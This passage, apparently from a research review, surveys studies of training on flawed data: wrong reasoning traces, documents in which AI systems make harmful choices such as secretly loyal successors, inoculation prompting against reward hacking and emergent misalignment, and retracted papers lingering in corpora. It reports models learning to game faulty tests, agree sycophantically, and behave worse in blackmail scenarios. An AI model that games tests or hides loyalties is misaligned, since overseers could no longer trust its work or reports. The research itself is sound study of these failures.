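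The final answer is also a very small part of the training text. Yu and colleagues' traces averaged 1,337 tokens, so a five-token answer would make up less than half a per cent of an average trace. In the disclaimer experiments, by contrast, most of the text supported the false claim. Wrong solutions to a problem also often disagree with one another, so no single wrong answer gets as much support.

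Wrong traces stop helping when the reasoning itself is bad. Chandra and colleagues had a model write solutions full of invented formulas and false lemmas, then mixed these with correct traces in different proportions.

| Training data for Gemma 2 2B | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|
| Correct traces | 23% |
| Ordinary traces with wrong answers | 19% |
| One quarter thoroughly flawed | 18% |
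| Half thoroughly flawed | 14% |
| All thoroughly flawed | 8% |

The model had scored 12 per cent before any finetuning, so training on the thoroughly flawed solutions made it worse. Wrong traces were also much less useful than correct ones in Countdown, a puzzle in which the player has to reach a target number from a few given numbers. Most of the task is finding the exact sequence of operations. Three models scored 16 to 21 per cent after training on wrong traces and 34 to 38 per cent after training on correct ones.

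The quality of the model that writes the traces matters for the same reason. In *Incentivizing Strong Reasoning from Weak Supervision*, Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on traces from much smaller models. It scored 60.2 per cent on a maths test before this training. Training on all the traces from a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher, right and wrong, lowered the score to 52.0, while training on only the correct ones raised it to 69.2. With a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher, the score rose to 71.2 with all the traces and 79.0 with only the correct ones. Filtering by final answer helps, especially with a weak teacher, whose wrong answers more often follow bad reasoning.

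In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) report the most favourable results for training on wrong solutions. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5 7B on correct step-by-step maths solutions and another on wrong ones. Both averaged about 53.5 per cent on maths tests, but on general reasoning tests the model trained on wrong solutions scored 66.2 per cent and the other scored 51.4. Tian and colleagues believe that wrong solutions are more varied, which stops the model from learning shortcuts that work only in maths.

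There are two reasons to be cautious about these results. First, the tests seem to measure both how a model reasons and whether it answers in the expected format. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.47 per cent on a multiple-choice test where guessing would give around 10 per cent. Second, Tian and colleagues had another model classify the errors in the 3,660 wrong maths traces, and it put 2,599 under "evaluation system", 195 under logical errors and 27 under calculation. If "evaluation system" means what it suggests, many of these solutions failed because of how the answer was graded, and the mathematics may have been fine.

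The results on masking and on wrong traces are therefore compatible. Masking removes particular bad steps and keeps the rest, and the studies of reasoning traces show that the rest is often worth learning even if the bad steps stay in. How much the bad steps matter depends on how many there are, whether they recur, and whether the model still has to learn the basic form of the task. Most of Yu and colleagues' models had no earlier training in following instructions or reasoning at length, so they could learn something from almost any orderly solution. In Chandra and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5 1.5B already solved 53 per cent of the competition problems and gained little from traces of any kind.

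A rise in accuracy also doesn't rule out that a model learned some of the wrong answers. After training on wrong solutions, Qwen3 4B still failed on about 65 per cent of its training problems. Its new mistakes could repeat the ones it had trained on or be unrelated to them, and accuracy would be the same either way. Counting how often the model's mistakes match those in the training data, before and after training, would show whether it had learned the errors along with the method.

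## Training on bad behaviour that is described, condemned or requested

Models can learn behaviour from training text, as well as claims and solutions. A lot of writing about AI shows it behaving badly, from novels about machines that turn on their makers to research papers warning that a model might deceive its developers. Many of these texts present the behaviour as a danger, but a model trained on them might still mainly learn that AI systems lie and scheme, and then do the same when it answers as an AI assistant.

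### Documents about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this idea by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, mostly web text. For some models, they added machine-written documents, about 1 per cent of the total, in which AI systems face difficult choices. For instance, an AI designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The AI makes the acceptable choice in one set of documents and the harmful choice in the other.

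The researchers then gave each model similar two-option questions. They had generated documents for 2,671 of these questions and held back another 1,503 to see whether the effect would spread. They repeated the test after *post-training*, the finetuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, with a prompt describing the model as helpful, honest and harmless. These are the percentages of harmful choices.

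| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions | Matching questions after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text only | 45 | 40 | 34 |
| Web text without most discussion of AI | 31 | 22 | 28 |
| Harmful choices added throughout | 51 | 40 | 21 |
| Harmful choices added only in the last tenth | 67 | 60 | 42 |
| Acceptable choices added throughout | 9 | 6 | 9 |

Documents about acceptable choices had the largest effect, which carried over to the held-out questions and remained after post-training. Documents about harmful choices did little when the researchers spread them over all of training. After post-training, that model made fewer harmful choices than the one trained on web text alone. Tice and colleagues suggest that post-training can target bad behaviour more easily if the model learned about it early, but they have no firm explanation. The same kind of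 documents did much more damage when they came only near the end of training, and some of that damage remained after post-training.

The team had the resources for only one training run per condition, and a two-option question is a crude test of how a model behaves. The benefits may also be fragile. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) cites a study by OpenAI researchers in which similar documents improved a model's behaviour in situations close to those in the documents, but the improvement disappeared in more realistic tests or after training in reasoning.

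These results provide little evidence about condemned behaviour. The recipe for the documents specifies which choice the AI makes and why it avoids the alternative, but doesn't call for any judgement on the choice. Some documents may contain a judgement, since they include news articles and research papers, but the researchers did not compare documents with and without one. The rise from 45 to 51 per cent is therefore an effect of describing bad behaviour, and condemning the behaviour might or might not have prevented it.

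The model trained on filtered web text is more relevant to the question, because ordinary writing about AI includes many warnings. Harmful choices fell from 45 to 31 per cent when the filter removed writing about AI. But it removed neutral and favourable discussion along with the warnings, so the drop can't be attributed to removing the warnings alone.

The documents about acceptable choices often mention the bad behaviour too. In many of them, the AI considers the harmful option and rejects it. As in a good fact-check, most of the text is about the better alternative.

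### Asking for the behaviour during training

Developers face a harder problem when the assistant itself misbehaves in the training examples. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) and Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) proposed the same remedy in October 2025, in separate papers both titled *Inoculation Prompting*. The developer takes examples that show both a wanted and an unwanted trait, and adds an instruction to each one that asks for the unwanted trait, without changing the answer. The developer trains the model on these examples in the usual way, then removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

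In the simplest demonstration, Tan and colleagues rewrote the answers to school maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. After they finetuned GPT-4.1 on these answers, it used Spanish and capitals even for questions unrelated to maths. They then trained a new model with "You always speak in Spanish" before every example. When they tested it without that sentence, it answered in English but still often used capitals.

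Wichers and colleagues tried the method on programs that cheat. They trained a small Qwen model on solutions that recognised the one visible test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem, which researchers call *reward hacking*. Normal finetuning taught the model to cheat. They then tried four instructions that asked for such cheating. With two of them, the model wrote correct programs more often than before finetuning, although every solution it trained on was a cheat. It had apparently learned the form of the task from bad examples, much as agents learned from failed runs.

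The method also works against *emergent misalignment*, the spread from narrow to broad misbehaviour. For example, a model finetuned to write insecure code without warning the user may start to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. When Tan and colleagues put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before the insecure code, the broader misbehaviour almost disappeared, though the model still wrote insecure code.

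### Which wordings work

Changing the prompt between training and use isn't enough by itself. Tan and colleagues compared four additions to the insecure-code training examples.

| Addition | Broad misbehaviour afterwards |
|---|---|
| "You are a malicious, evil assistant" | Much reduced |
| A description of a model whose code often contains a subtle error | Much reduced |
| A similar description of a model that writes code, with no mention of errors | Not reduced |
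| A meaningless string of characters | Not reduced |

In the cheating experiment, unrelated instructions, such as avoiding the programming language C#, also did much worse than requests to cheat. Wichers and colleagues measured how strongly each prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before any training. Prompts that brought it out more strongly tended to work better as inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four cases. In a fifth case, the original model followed none of the requests, so the measure could not predict which would work.

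Small changes in the wording of an inoculation prompt can greatly affect how well it works. In one experiment, the training data taught a model to agree with users about their maths. The prompt "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well, but replacing "Behave" with "Respond" made it much less effective.

A prompt can also acquire its effect through training. Tan and colleagues first taught a model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. The prompt "You are Bob" then suppressed Spanish about as well as a direct request for Spanish did. The effect was weaker in an equivalent test with Alice, who wrote in capitals.

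Both teams' findings fit the explanation suggested for the instruction to pretend, that the prompt leaves training less to change. Tan and colleagues propose much the same mechanism. A later method in *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) further supports this explanation because it works without any prompt wording. The researchers trained a small set of extra weights to misbehave, attached them to the model and kept them fixed during the main training, then removed them. This also suppressed the unwanted trait, and the training loss started lower with the extra weights attached, as the explanation predicts.

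The request may therefore work by some means other than giving permission. A member of Wichers and colleagues' project, commenting on *Inoculation prompting*, an online post about the work, said the original theory was that the request would give permission by making cheating count as obedience. The commenter now thinks the request makes the model behave worse than the training examples, so training no longer pushes it towards misbehaviour.

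### Behaviour that comes back

An inoculated model usually retains the behaviour, and some prompts still bring it out. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that these prompts need not request the behaviour. In one experiment they finetuned GPT-4.1 on data that included 90 answers matching Adolf Hitler's biography, such as one naming Wagner as a favourite composer. When a question used the same format as those answers, the model said its name was Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

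The researchers trained ten more copies with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of these copies claimed to be Hitler almost every time they were given the prompt, but rarely or never without it. The copies also made the claim at substantial rates when given the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters", although the rates varied widely between copies. The models had apparently linked the behaviour more to the words and form of the training prompt than to its meaning.

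*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) also reports that a negated version of the training prompt often still brings out the behaviour. How much of the behaviour a prompt brings out seems to depend on how similar it is to the training prompt inside the model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that prompts recovered more of the behaviour when they produced activations closer to the training prompt's.

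A legitimate reason for the request doesn't eliminate misaligned behaviour. An earlier study had found no broad misbehaviour when users in the training data asked for insecure code for teaching purposes. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the test with questions that mentioned preparing materials for a class. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1 per cent of the time, but GPT-4o did so only 0.3 per cent of the time.

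Training a model on answers it wrote itself under the inoculation prompt helped in some cases. A model assigns higher probability to such answers than to another model's. With the exact training prompt in place, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 11.6 per cent of the time after training on its own answers and 21.6 per cent after training on another model's. Prompts with a similar or opposite meaning no longer had any effect. Training on its own answers did not help Qwen3 32B. Including the reasoning behind the answers also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

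Good examples without the request may protect better. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) set aside 5 per cent of the data as examples that showed only the wanted trait. They paired these with various other prompts, including negations of the request, and repeated the examples until they made up a quarter of the training. The unwanted trait then appeared much less under prompts that didn't ask for it. In the tag experiments, unmarked texts similarly trained the model to respond differently when the mark was missing.

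Anyone who types the request can still bring the behaviour back. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) trained models on reckless sports advice, replacing the English request with a new token that they deleted before testing. In a Qwen model trained with Dymkiewicz and colleagues' method, typing the English request produced misaligned answers 32 per cent of the time, compared with 0.1 per cent with the new token. But an attacker with access to the weights could recover part of the behaviour in two of the three models tested, so the method mostly hides the behaviour.

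### How much any fixed prompt would do

Part of the benefit may not depend on what the prompt asks for. A model always trained with the same opening words can learn to show everything it picked up in training, good and bad, mainly after those words. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, looked for this effect in seven setups based on the two original papers. One of their irrelevant prompts was a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise.

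Irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed some traits, including wanted ones, but the results depended heavily on the setup. They suppressed nothing in the setup with Spanish and capitals. Riché and Warncke also replaced the single inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrasings, so that the model could not rely on a fixed wording. This usually restored the wanted trait, but often brought back the unwanted one too. Rephrasing removed the protection altogether in the setup with insecure code.

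They could not determine how much of the benefit comes from having a fixed prompt, and their models were weaker than GPT-4.1. A fixed prompt is unlikely to explain the whole benefit, because the placebo did so badly in Tan and colleagues' comparison. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* also compares requests with placebo prompts, in models like those of Tice and colleagues. Strong requests cut emergent misalignment from around 7 per cent to 0.2–0.3 per cent, and requests helped more than placebos. The disclaimers on false documents are another reason to doubt that a fixed prompt explains the whole benefit, because they were also fixed opening words but hardly affected belief in plausible claims.

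### Results from reinforcement learning

In *reinforcement learning*, a model produces its own attempts, a program grades them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the grader has a loophole, training rewards the model for finding it. Asking the model to cheat then has an obvious drawback, because it makes the model cheat more often during training.

The reported benefits of inoculation vary, partly because researchers measure different things. Some measure whether the cheating spreads into other misbehaviour. Riché and colleagues cite an Anthropic study in which inoculation reduced that spread by 75 to 90 per cent. Jose and Stastny also found a clear benefit, but they mention a replication by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute that found none.

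In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two Qwen models trained with an instruction to cheat did so nearly all the time during training, and almost never after the researchers removed the instruction. However, Africa and Holmes, citing another 2026 study, say that requesting bad behaviour in training only partly protects against reward hacking in reinforcement learning. Anthropic has used the method in training Claude Opus 4.6, and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

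The best wording may also depend on the kind of training. *Alex Mallen's Shortform* points out that general prompts worked well in Anthropic's reinforcement learning, while prompts had to describe the particular misbehaviour in the finetuning experiments by Wichers and colleagues, who included Mallen.

### Documents that approve of cheating

If a sentence in the prompt can stop cheating from spreading into wider misbehaviour, training the model beforehand on documents with the same message might also work. Jose and Stastny tested this by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents (roughly 200 million tokens) that presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find flaws in their tests. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with faulty tests, and it learned to cheat.

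Before the coding practice, the documents seemed to have worked. The model spoke well of reward hacking, kept to this view in debates and approved of its own cheating. But once it had learned to cheat, it misbehaved more in other situations than a model that had never seen the documents. The tests included opportunities to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. On a combined misbehaviour score, the runs with documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and those without them between 0.25 and 0.36. Using an inoculation prompt on the original model kept the score close to that of models that had never learned to cheat.

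Jose and Stastny wrote another 19,000 documents describing reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. A model trained on these gave more answers of that kind after it learned to cheat. The researchers conclude that synthetic documents can create a new association more easily than they can break an old one, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

The documents may even have strengthened the existing link between reward hacking and misalignment, as Jose and Stastny also suspect. One document opens with a well-known 2016 demonstration that "felt like a warning", in which an AI-controlled boat circled endlessly to collect points. Defending cheating in this way means mentioning its bad reputation, just as debunking a rumour means repeating it.

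A developer can also remove a prompt, while the effect of the documents stays in the weights. The model trained on documents learned to cheat sooner, so cheating had become more natural to it, but nothing confined this change to a particular context. That doesn't explain why the cheating led to worse behaviour elsewhere, and the study covers one model and one set of problems. Developers who train models on written principles may also use far more text than the study did.

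### Requests and condemnations

The prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant" is harsher than most condemnations. It works because it attributes the bad qualities to the assistant, which makes the bad answers that follow more likely. A statement that an answer is malicious and that no assistant should give it uses similar words, but it doesn't make such an answer more likely to come next. If anything, it makes a better one more likely. The instruction to pretend differed from the disclaimers on false documents in the same way.

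Reinforcement learning can test whether condemning a behaviour keeps a model from learning it, although the setting differs because the model chooses what to do. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) trained four models with system prompts that ranged from requesting reward hacking to prohibiting it. Prohibitions delayed the cheating and made it less common, but all four models learned to cheat. One of them could still identify the tricks as cheating, yet described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating.

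A prohibition therefore has an advantage in this setting, since a model that cheats less often is also rewarded for cheating less often. That advantage is absent in finetuning on fixed examples, because the bad answer is already in the data and the model trains on it whatever the opening words are.

Neither result transfers directly to ordinary documents. A news report about an AI that lied describes another system's conduct, while the examples in inoculation prompting are the assistant's own replies. Adding a request for the lie to the report would make little sense, and it might not change what the model learns about AI systems in general.

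*Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* examines models that learn to agree with users' wrong answers to maths problems. A good reply has to reject the mistake and give the correct answer, which inoculated models rarely did. A request for a false answer can explain why it appears in the training data, but the model still has to learn the true answer from somewhere else.

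## Retracted papers and debunked claims in released models

Researchers choose the training data in a finetuning experiment, but with a released model they can only ask about claims that journals or fact-checkers have already rejected and see whether the model repeats them. If it does, the verdict may have been in the training data and had no effect, or it may have been lost before training. Several programs process a web page before a model trains on it, and each can drop a short warning.

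### How data preparation removes verdicts

Some journals replace a retracted article with a notice. Others leave the article in place and publish the notice separately with its own DOI (a publication's permanent identifier), so a training collection can include the article but not the notice. Thelwall and colleagues had to allow for both practices when they removed duplicates from their list of retractions.

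A failed replication doesn't usually lead to a retraction, so the pages of the papers it undermines carry no warning. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026) gives the example of ego depletion, the idea that using self-control temporarily leaves people with less of it. A large study across many laboratories found little support for the idea in 2016, but the original paper and many follow-up experiments present it as real.

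Even a verdict on the same page as the claim can be lost during *text extraction*, when a program picks out the main text and drops menus, adverts and footers. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026) describes an older program, jusText, that divides a page into blocks and classifies each one by features such as its length, share of links and number of common words. These features would probably count against a retraction banner, because it is short and may consist mainly of a link to the notice.

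Newer programs also lose text. In the *WCXB* benchmark (2026), Trafilatura recovered 69.5 per cent of the passages it should have kept, and Resiliparse recovered 74.5 per cent. Developers used these programs to build major training collections such as FineWeb and Dolma, according to *AICC* (2025). The figures cover all kinds of passages, so the rate for warnings could be higher or lower. Both programs do worse than average on forums and question-and-answer pages, where corrections are often in replies.

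Developers may then filter the extracted text line by line. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes rules that discard any line that is mainly in capitals or contains only one word, because such lines tend to be menu items and buttons. Either rule would remove a banner that reads "RETRACTED". A recent pipeline, *FLUX* (2026), has nearly the same rules. The word would survive at the start of an ordinary title, as in "RETRACTED: Visfatin: a protein secreted by visceral fat". These effects are inferred from the wording of the rules, not from a count of lost banners.

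Removing near-duplicates can delete a verdict or preserve it. Web crawlers visit the same page repeatedly, so a collection may contain a paper both with and without its retraction notice. If two copies of a 5,000-word paper differ only by a 100-word notice, a program will probably treat them as duplicates and keep one. *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024) describes a method that keeps the more recent copy, which is more likely to include the notice. *RedPajama* (2024) describes a web collection whose developers worked from the newest crawl to the oldest, which should have the same effect.

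However, a recent crawl can contain old text. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) collected monthly versions of 5,000 Wikipedia articles and measured which versions several models predicted best. The RedPajama models had trained on a March 2023 copy of Wikipedia but best predicted versions from 2019. One of the Falcon models had trained only on web pages, excluding Wikipedia's own site. It still best predicted versions from around January 2020 because other sites had copied the articles, and corrections to the original pages don't reach those copies.

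Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often the verdicts were still present in finished collections. One was peS2o, Dolma's collection of academic papers. Gracia searched it for 38,422 papers that journals had retracted before December 2022 and found about 12,200. The collection contained no mention of the retraction for 115 of the 145 papers sampled, or 79 per cent.

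The results for official corrections to EU law were similar. Gracia could check 2,082 corrected errors in a collection of legal texts, and 1,989 were still there. Gracia also confirmed copies of 124 corrected errors in a collection of French and Italian web pages. For 113 of these, the confirmed copy was outside the EU's own websites.

An AI model did almost all the reading and classifying for this study, and several quality checks failed at the first attempt. Gracia co-founded a company that develops the measuring tool. Still, the uncertainty range for unmarked retractions is 72 to 85 per cent, so most of the verdicts would be missing even at the low end.

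Journals also retract papers with sound findings, so a retraction notice missing from the training data wouldn't always have refuted the paper. A model that repeats the finding of a plagiarised paper, for example, may be repeating something true. A notice can give several reasons, and among the retracted papers that Gracia matched, the notice mentioned errors or unreliable results for 27 per cent, plagiarism for 11 per cent and duplicate publication for 10 per cent.

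### Whether models recognise a retraction

Thelwall's 2026 study was meant to give models the best possible chance of recognizing retractions. Its 161 articles came from a list of the retracted or questioned articles that had received the most attention in the news, on Wikipedia and on social media. All the retractions occurred at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs. The prompt asked whether an article had been retracted, for what reason, and what the notice said word for word.

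Even so, the best of the three models, OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B, recognised only 18 per cent of the retractions. Google's Gemma 3 27B recognised 16 per cent and DeepSeek R1 70B 12 per cent. All three tended to recognise the same articles.

To check for false alarms, Thelwall asked the models the same question about 34,070 articles from eight journals published by MDPI. Given only titles and abstracts, the models wrongly reported a retraction 28 times and correctly denied one about 48,800 times. Given the full text, they raised 55 false alarms and correctly denied a retraction about 49,000 times, though in nearly 47,000 further cases the answer was missing or in the wrong format. The false-alarm rate of about 0.1 per cent suggests that the correct answers were not due to chance alone.

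The correct answers may have been partly guesswork. The retracted articles were famous and some made sensational claims, while the others were ordinary papers from one publisher, so a model could guess from the subject alone that an article had been retracted. For one paper on superconductivity near room temperature, Gemma attributed the retraction to fabricated data and doubts about reproducibility, but the journal's notice was about where the materials came from and how the authors had measured and processed the data. Such errors were common in the explanations, and in some cases where the model wrongly called an article retracted, it also made up a detailed notice.

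Thelwall also considered whether the models reported retractions because they had detected errors in the papers. When asked to look for clear errors, the models reported some in 58 to almost 100 per cent of the articles, depending on the model and the journal. If they had inferred retractions from these apparent errors, they would have wrongly reported far more articles as retracted.

A study of 21 chatbots by Konradin Metze and colleagues, described in Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study*, suggests that chatbots can learn that a researcher's work is suspect without learning which of his papers were retracted. The researchers gave the chatbots a list of 132 papers. Fifty were retracted papers by Joachim Boldt, who has more retractions than any other researcher on Retraction Watch's list. Another 50 were papers by Boldt that are still valid,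 and the rest were by other people called J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of the retracted papers. They wrongly called almost 18 per cent of Joachim Boldt's valid papers retracted, compared with about 4.5 per cent of those by his namesakes. This general suspicion helps readers somewhat, but it wrongly discredits valid papers, and readers may still take the retracted ones as sound.

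### Whether models repeat the findings

The earlier study by Thelwall and colleagues tested whether a retraction affected GPT-4o mini's answers when the question didn't mention it. They asked the model to rate the quality of 217 articles, most retracted and the rest corrected or under suspicion. It rated each article 30 times from the title and abstract, on the four-star scale of the UK's national research assessment. None of the 6,510 resulting reports mentioned a retraction or correction, and 73 per cent of the articles averaged between three and four stars.

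The researchers had also accidentally submitted two articles whose abstracts the journals had replaced with retraction notices. These averaged 1.01 and 1.13 stars. Notices in the prompt evidently had a strong effect, although they also contained no research to rate.

They also asked whether each of the 61 claims from retracted papers, such as the one about the cheetah, was true, repeating each question ten times. They had left out papers retracted only for duplicate publication or ethical violations.

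| GPT-4o mini's answer | Share of 610 answers |
|---|---|
| True or likely to be true | 43.8% |
| Consistent with research | 9.5% |
| Partly true | 13.0% |
| Debated or uncertain | 11.0% |
| Not true or not established | 14.6% |
| Not supported by research | 7.0% |
| False | 1.1% |

The model called 12 of the claims true all ten times and gave only negative answers for five others. Three of those five were about COVID-19, and Thelwall and colleagues suggest that the model either had trained on a lot of text about such claims or had special safeguards for them.

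Models may therefore do better now on claims that many people have publicly refuted than they did at the time of TruthfulQA, a 2021 set of questions designed to draw out popular misconceptions. Chauhan cites TruthfulQA as evidence that models can reproduce false beliefs that are common in their training text.

Models can still treat less familiar refuted claims as reliable. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal report asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on how soy labels affect taste. ChatGPT named a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most relevant, though the journal had retracted it in 2017. It also recommended a paper on the immune system that had been discredited in 2024 because of falsified data. These are two selected examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

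The fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several models about false claims and fake images circulating online. Multiple models repeated misinformation before and after Full Fact published its fact checks. But a new fact check can't affect the weights of a model that has already finished training, so mistakes made soon after publication are better evidence of how well a chatbot searches the web than of what it learns from refutations.

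### Studies that test both

Researchers have to ask a model about both a paper's finding and its retraction to find out whether the verdict was lost at recall.

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025) addressed part of this question in *AI misuse of retracted literature*. They took the conclusions of 93 retracted stem cell papers and asked three chatbots which study had reached each conclusion.

| Chatbot | Used the retracted paper | Mentioned the retraction | Invented a reference |
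|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 74 | 46 | 5 |
| Grok 3 | 69 | 32 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1 | 0 | 82 |

The paper's text gives slightly different counts in places. When they used a retracted paper, ChatGPT mentioned the retraction unprompted 62 per cent of the time and Grok 46 per cent. Each chatbot got only one question per paper, so it is unclear whether it would have recognised the other retractions if asked directly. DeepSeek mostly made up studies, so its low score in the first column is not a sign of caution. No chatbot wrongly called any of 20 valid papers retracted.

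In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. For each article, they asked for an overview of the topic and a list of relevant papers, then for a summary of the article, and finally whether and why it had been retracted. Microsoft Copilot included the retracted article in its overview without a warning for two of the 15, and SciSpace, a tool made for researchers, did so for eight.

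ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight articles. Its overviews included only three of the retracted articles without marking them as retracted. For at least four articles, it therefore made errors only when a question named the article. A tool can leave a retracted article out of an overview without recognising the retraction, because it may simply have cited other papers. The totals don't show the opposite combination, in which a tool recognises a retraction but still recommends the paper.

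Some of these tools search the web, so the results can't be attributed to training alone. ChatGPT gave links in its answers to half of Yao and colleagues' questions about valid papers, which suggests that it was searching the web in that study too.

Gracia asked five models 59 questions about EU laws whose official corrections changed the answers, without giving the models any documents. Of the 295 answers, 167 matched neither the erroneous text nor the corrected one. Of the 127 that matched one of them, 57 (45 per cent) matched the erroneous text.

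Gracia then showed the models both versions of each passage and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected version 53 per cent of the time, and the four larger models mostly picked whichever passage came second. When each passage carried a date and a label saying whether it was the original or the correction, the larger models were right 99 to 100 per cent of the time. Loss at recall seems an unlikely explanation for the failures without dates and labels, because seeing both texts in full should have helped the models remember which was valid. But it is unclear whether they had ever trained on the corrections.

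### Why answers alone don't identify the cause

Training data contains a lot of text about a retracted finding besides the retraction itself, and much of it treats the finding as sound. A model may repeat the finding because of that text, so the repetition doesn't show that the model trained on the retraction and failed to learn from it.

Most of the text about a retracted paper usually predates the retraction. The Wansink paper has 94 citations, 75 of them from before the journal withdrew it. The immune-system paper has 529, 469 of them from before its retraction. Those earlier citing papers could not have mentioned the retractions, and few authors go back to correct a citation. News stories, such as the Live Science article about the cheetah skull, have the same problem.

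Later papers add more text that relies on retracted work. Gracia drew a random sample of retracted papers and found that 53 per cent had at least one citation from a year or more after the retraction. The median was one such citation and the maximum was 637. Gracia confirmed the wording of 24 late citations. None mentioned the retraction, and 15 relied on the retracted paper's results. Publishers' websites blocked many of the pages, so this check failed its own quality test and the 24 citations are only examples.

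A model trained on a hundred endorsements of a finding and one retraction notice may repeat the finding because the endorsements outnumber the notice, even if it learned as much from the notice as from any other document. In the tag experiments, the effect of a mark also depended on the content of the other texts.

A model may also agree with a retracted claim because it agrees with most plausible claims. Thelwall and colleagues didn't ask GPT-4o mini about findings from sound papers. If it would have endorsed two-thirds of those too, the retractions made no difference to its answers. But its agreement with retracted claims would then be weak evidence that it had learned them from the retracted papers. Some retracted claims may also be true or have support from other research.

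Finding the error in a model's training data doesn't establish the cause either. Gracia compared a general model with a legal model built from it by further training on legal texts, including the collection with the uncorrected EU laws. On 1,602 pairs of passages, the legal model preferred the erroneous version 53.0 per cent of the time and the general model 54.6 per cent. Gracia had expected the legal model to favour the errors by at least five points. The general model may already have been trained on web copies of the same laws, or a small difference in wording may have little effect on the score.

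### What an open training corpus would allow

Anyone can search the training text of an open model such as OLMo, so researchers could count the endorsements and verdicts for each retracted paper. They could adapt the method of Cheng and colleagues, who built a search index of several training collections containing nearly four trillion tokens. For each Wikipedia article, Cheng and colleagues retrieved the ten most similar documents and discarded any that differed too much from every version of the article. They then matched each remaining document to the monthly version it most resembled. In a collection called the Pile, the most common version was from March 2020, which was also the version that models trained on the Pile predicted best.

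For retracted papers, researchers would look for versions of the article with and without its retraction notice. They would also have to find separate notices, news stories and later papers that cite the finding, and judge whether each accepts or rejects it. They could then turn off web search, ask the model separately about each paper's finding and its retraction, and compare the answers across several groups.

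| Papers in the corpus | Verdict in the corpus | What the group would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted before the corpus was complete | In the same document as the article | Whether the model uses a verdict next to the claim |
| Retracted before the corpus was complete | Only in a separate document | Whether the model connects the two |
| Retracted before the corpus was complete | None | What happens when the verdict is lost before training |
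| Retracted afterwards | None possible | How readily the model accepts such findings with no verdict |
| Never retracted | None | How readily it accepts any finding, and how often it invents retractions |

There should be enough papers for this. If Gracia's sample is representative, peS2o has about 9,700 retracted papers whose retraction isn't mentioned anywhere in the collection, and about 2,500 whose retraction is. For the group retracted afterwards, researchers could start with the 91 papers that Paul and colleagues found in Dolma, but they would need questions selected without the help of an OLMo model.

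Researchers would have to compare papers from the same field with similar numbers of endorsements, because a notorious fraud attracts more notices, news stories and citations than an obscure mistake. Papers retracted shortly before and shortly after the corpus was complete would be especially useful, because whether a retraction came before or after that date is largely accidental. If the model presented the findings of both groups as true equally often, the verdicts in its training data probably had little effect on those answers. If it could still identify the earlier retractions when asked, it had learned the verdicts but failed to recall them when discussing the findings.

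Even a careful comparison could miss a difference between the groups, such as how implausible the findings were to begin with. Researchers could rule this out by training two copies of a small model on the same corpus, except that one copy's data would omit the retraction notices for a random half of the papers. The copies would then differ only in whether they had trained on those notices.

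## Tracing a false answer back to its training documents

*Training-data attribution* aims to trace a model's answer back to the documents behind it. An experiment with two copies of a model works in the other direction, from a chosen set of papers to the model's answers. With a reliable attribution method, a developer could take the false answer that *Acinonyx kurteni* is the earliest cheetah and get a list of the pages responsible. The list might include the 2008 news story, but it might also include the article in which Deng exposed the fake.

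Calling a document responsible for a false answer usually means that the model would not have given that answer without training on the document. A developer could test this by removing the document, retraining the model and repeating the question. But every document would need its own training run, and a pretraining collection can have hundreds of millions of documents, so researchers try to estimate the result from a single trained model.

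### Influence functions

The best-known estimate is the *influence function*, which comes from statistics. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a formula that looks like this with d for a training document and q for a question together with its answer:

I(d, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(d)

Without the middle term, this is the product of gradients that Krasheninnikov and colleagues used to explain their tags. The product is positive when training on one text also improves the prediction of the other. Here the *document gradient*, ∇L(d), is computed on the training document, and the *query gradient*, ∇L(q), is computed on the answer.

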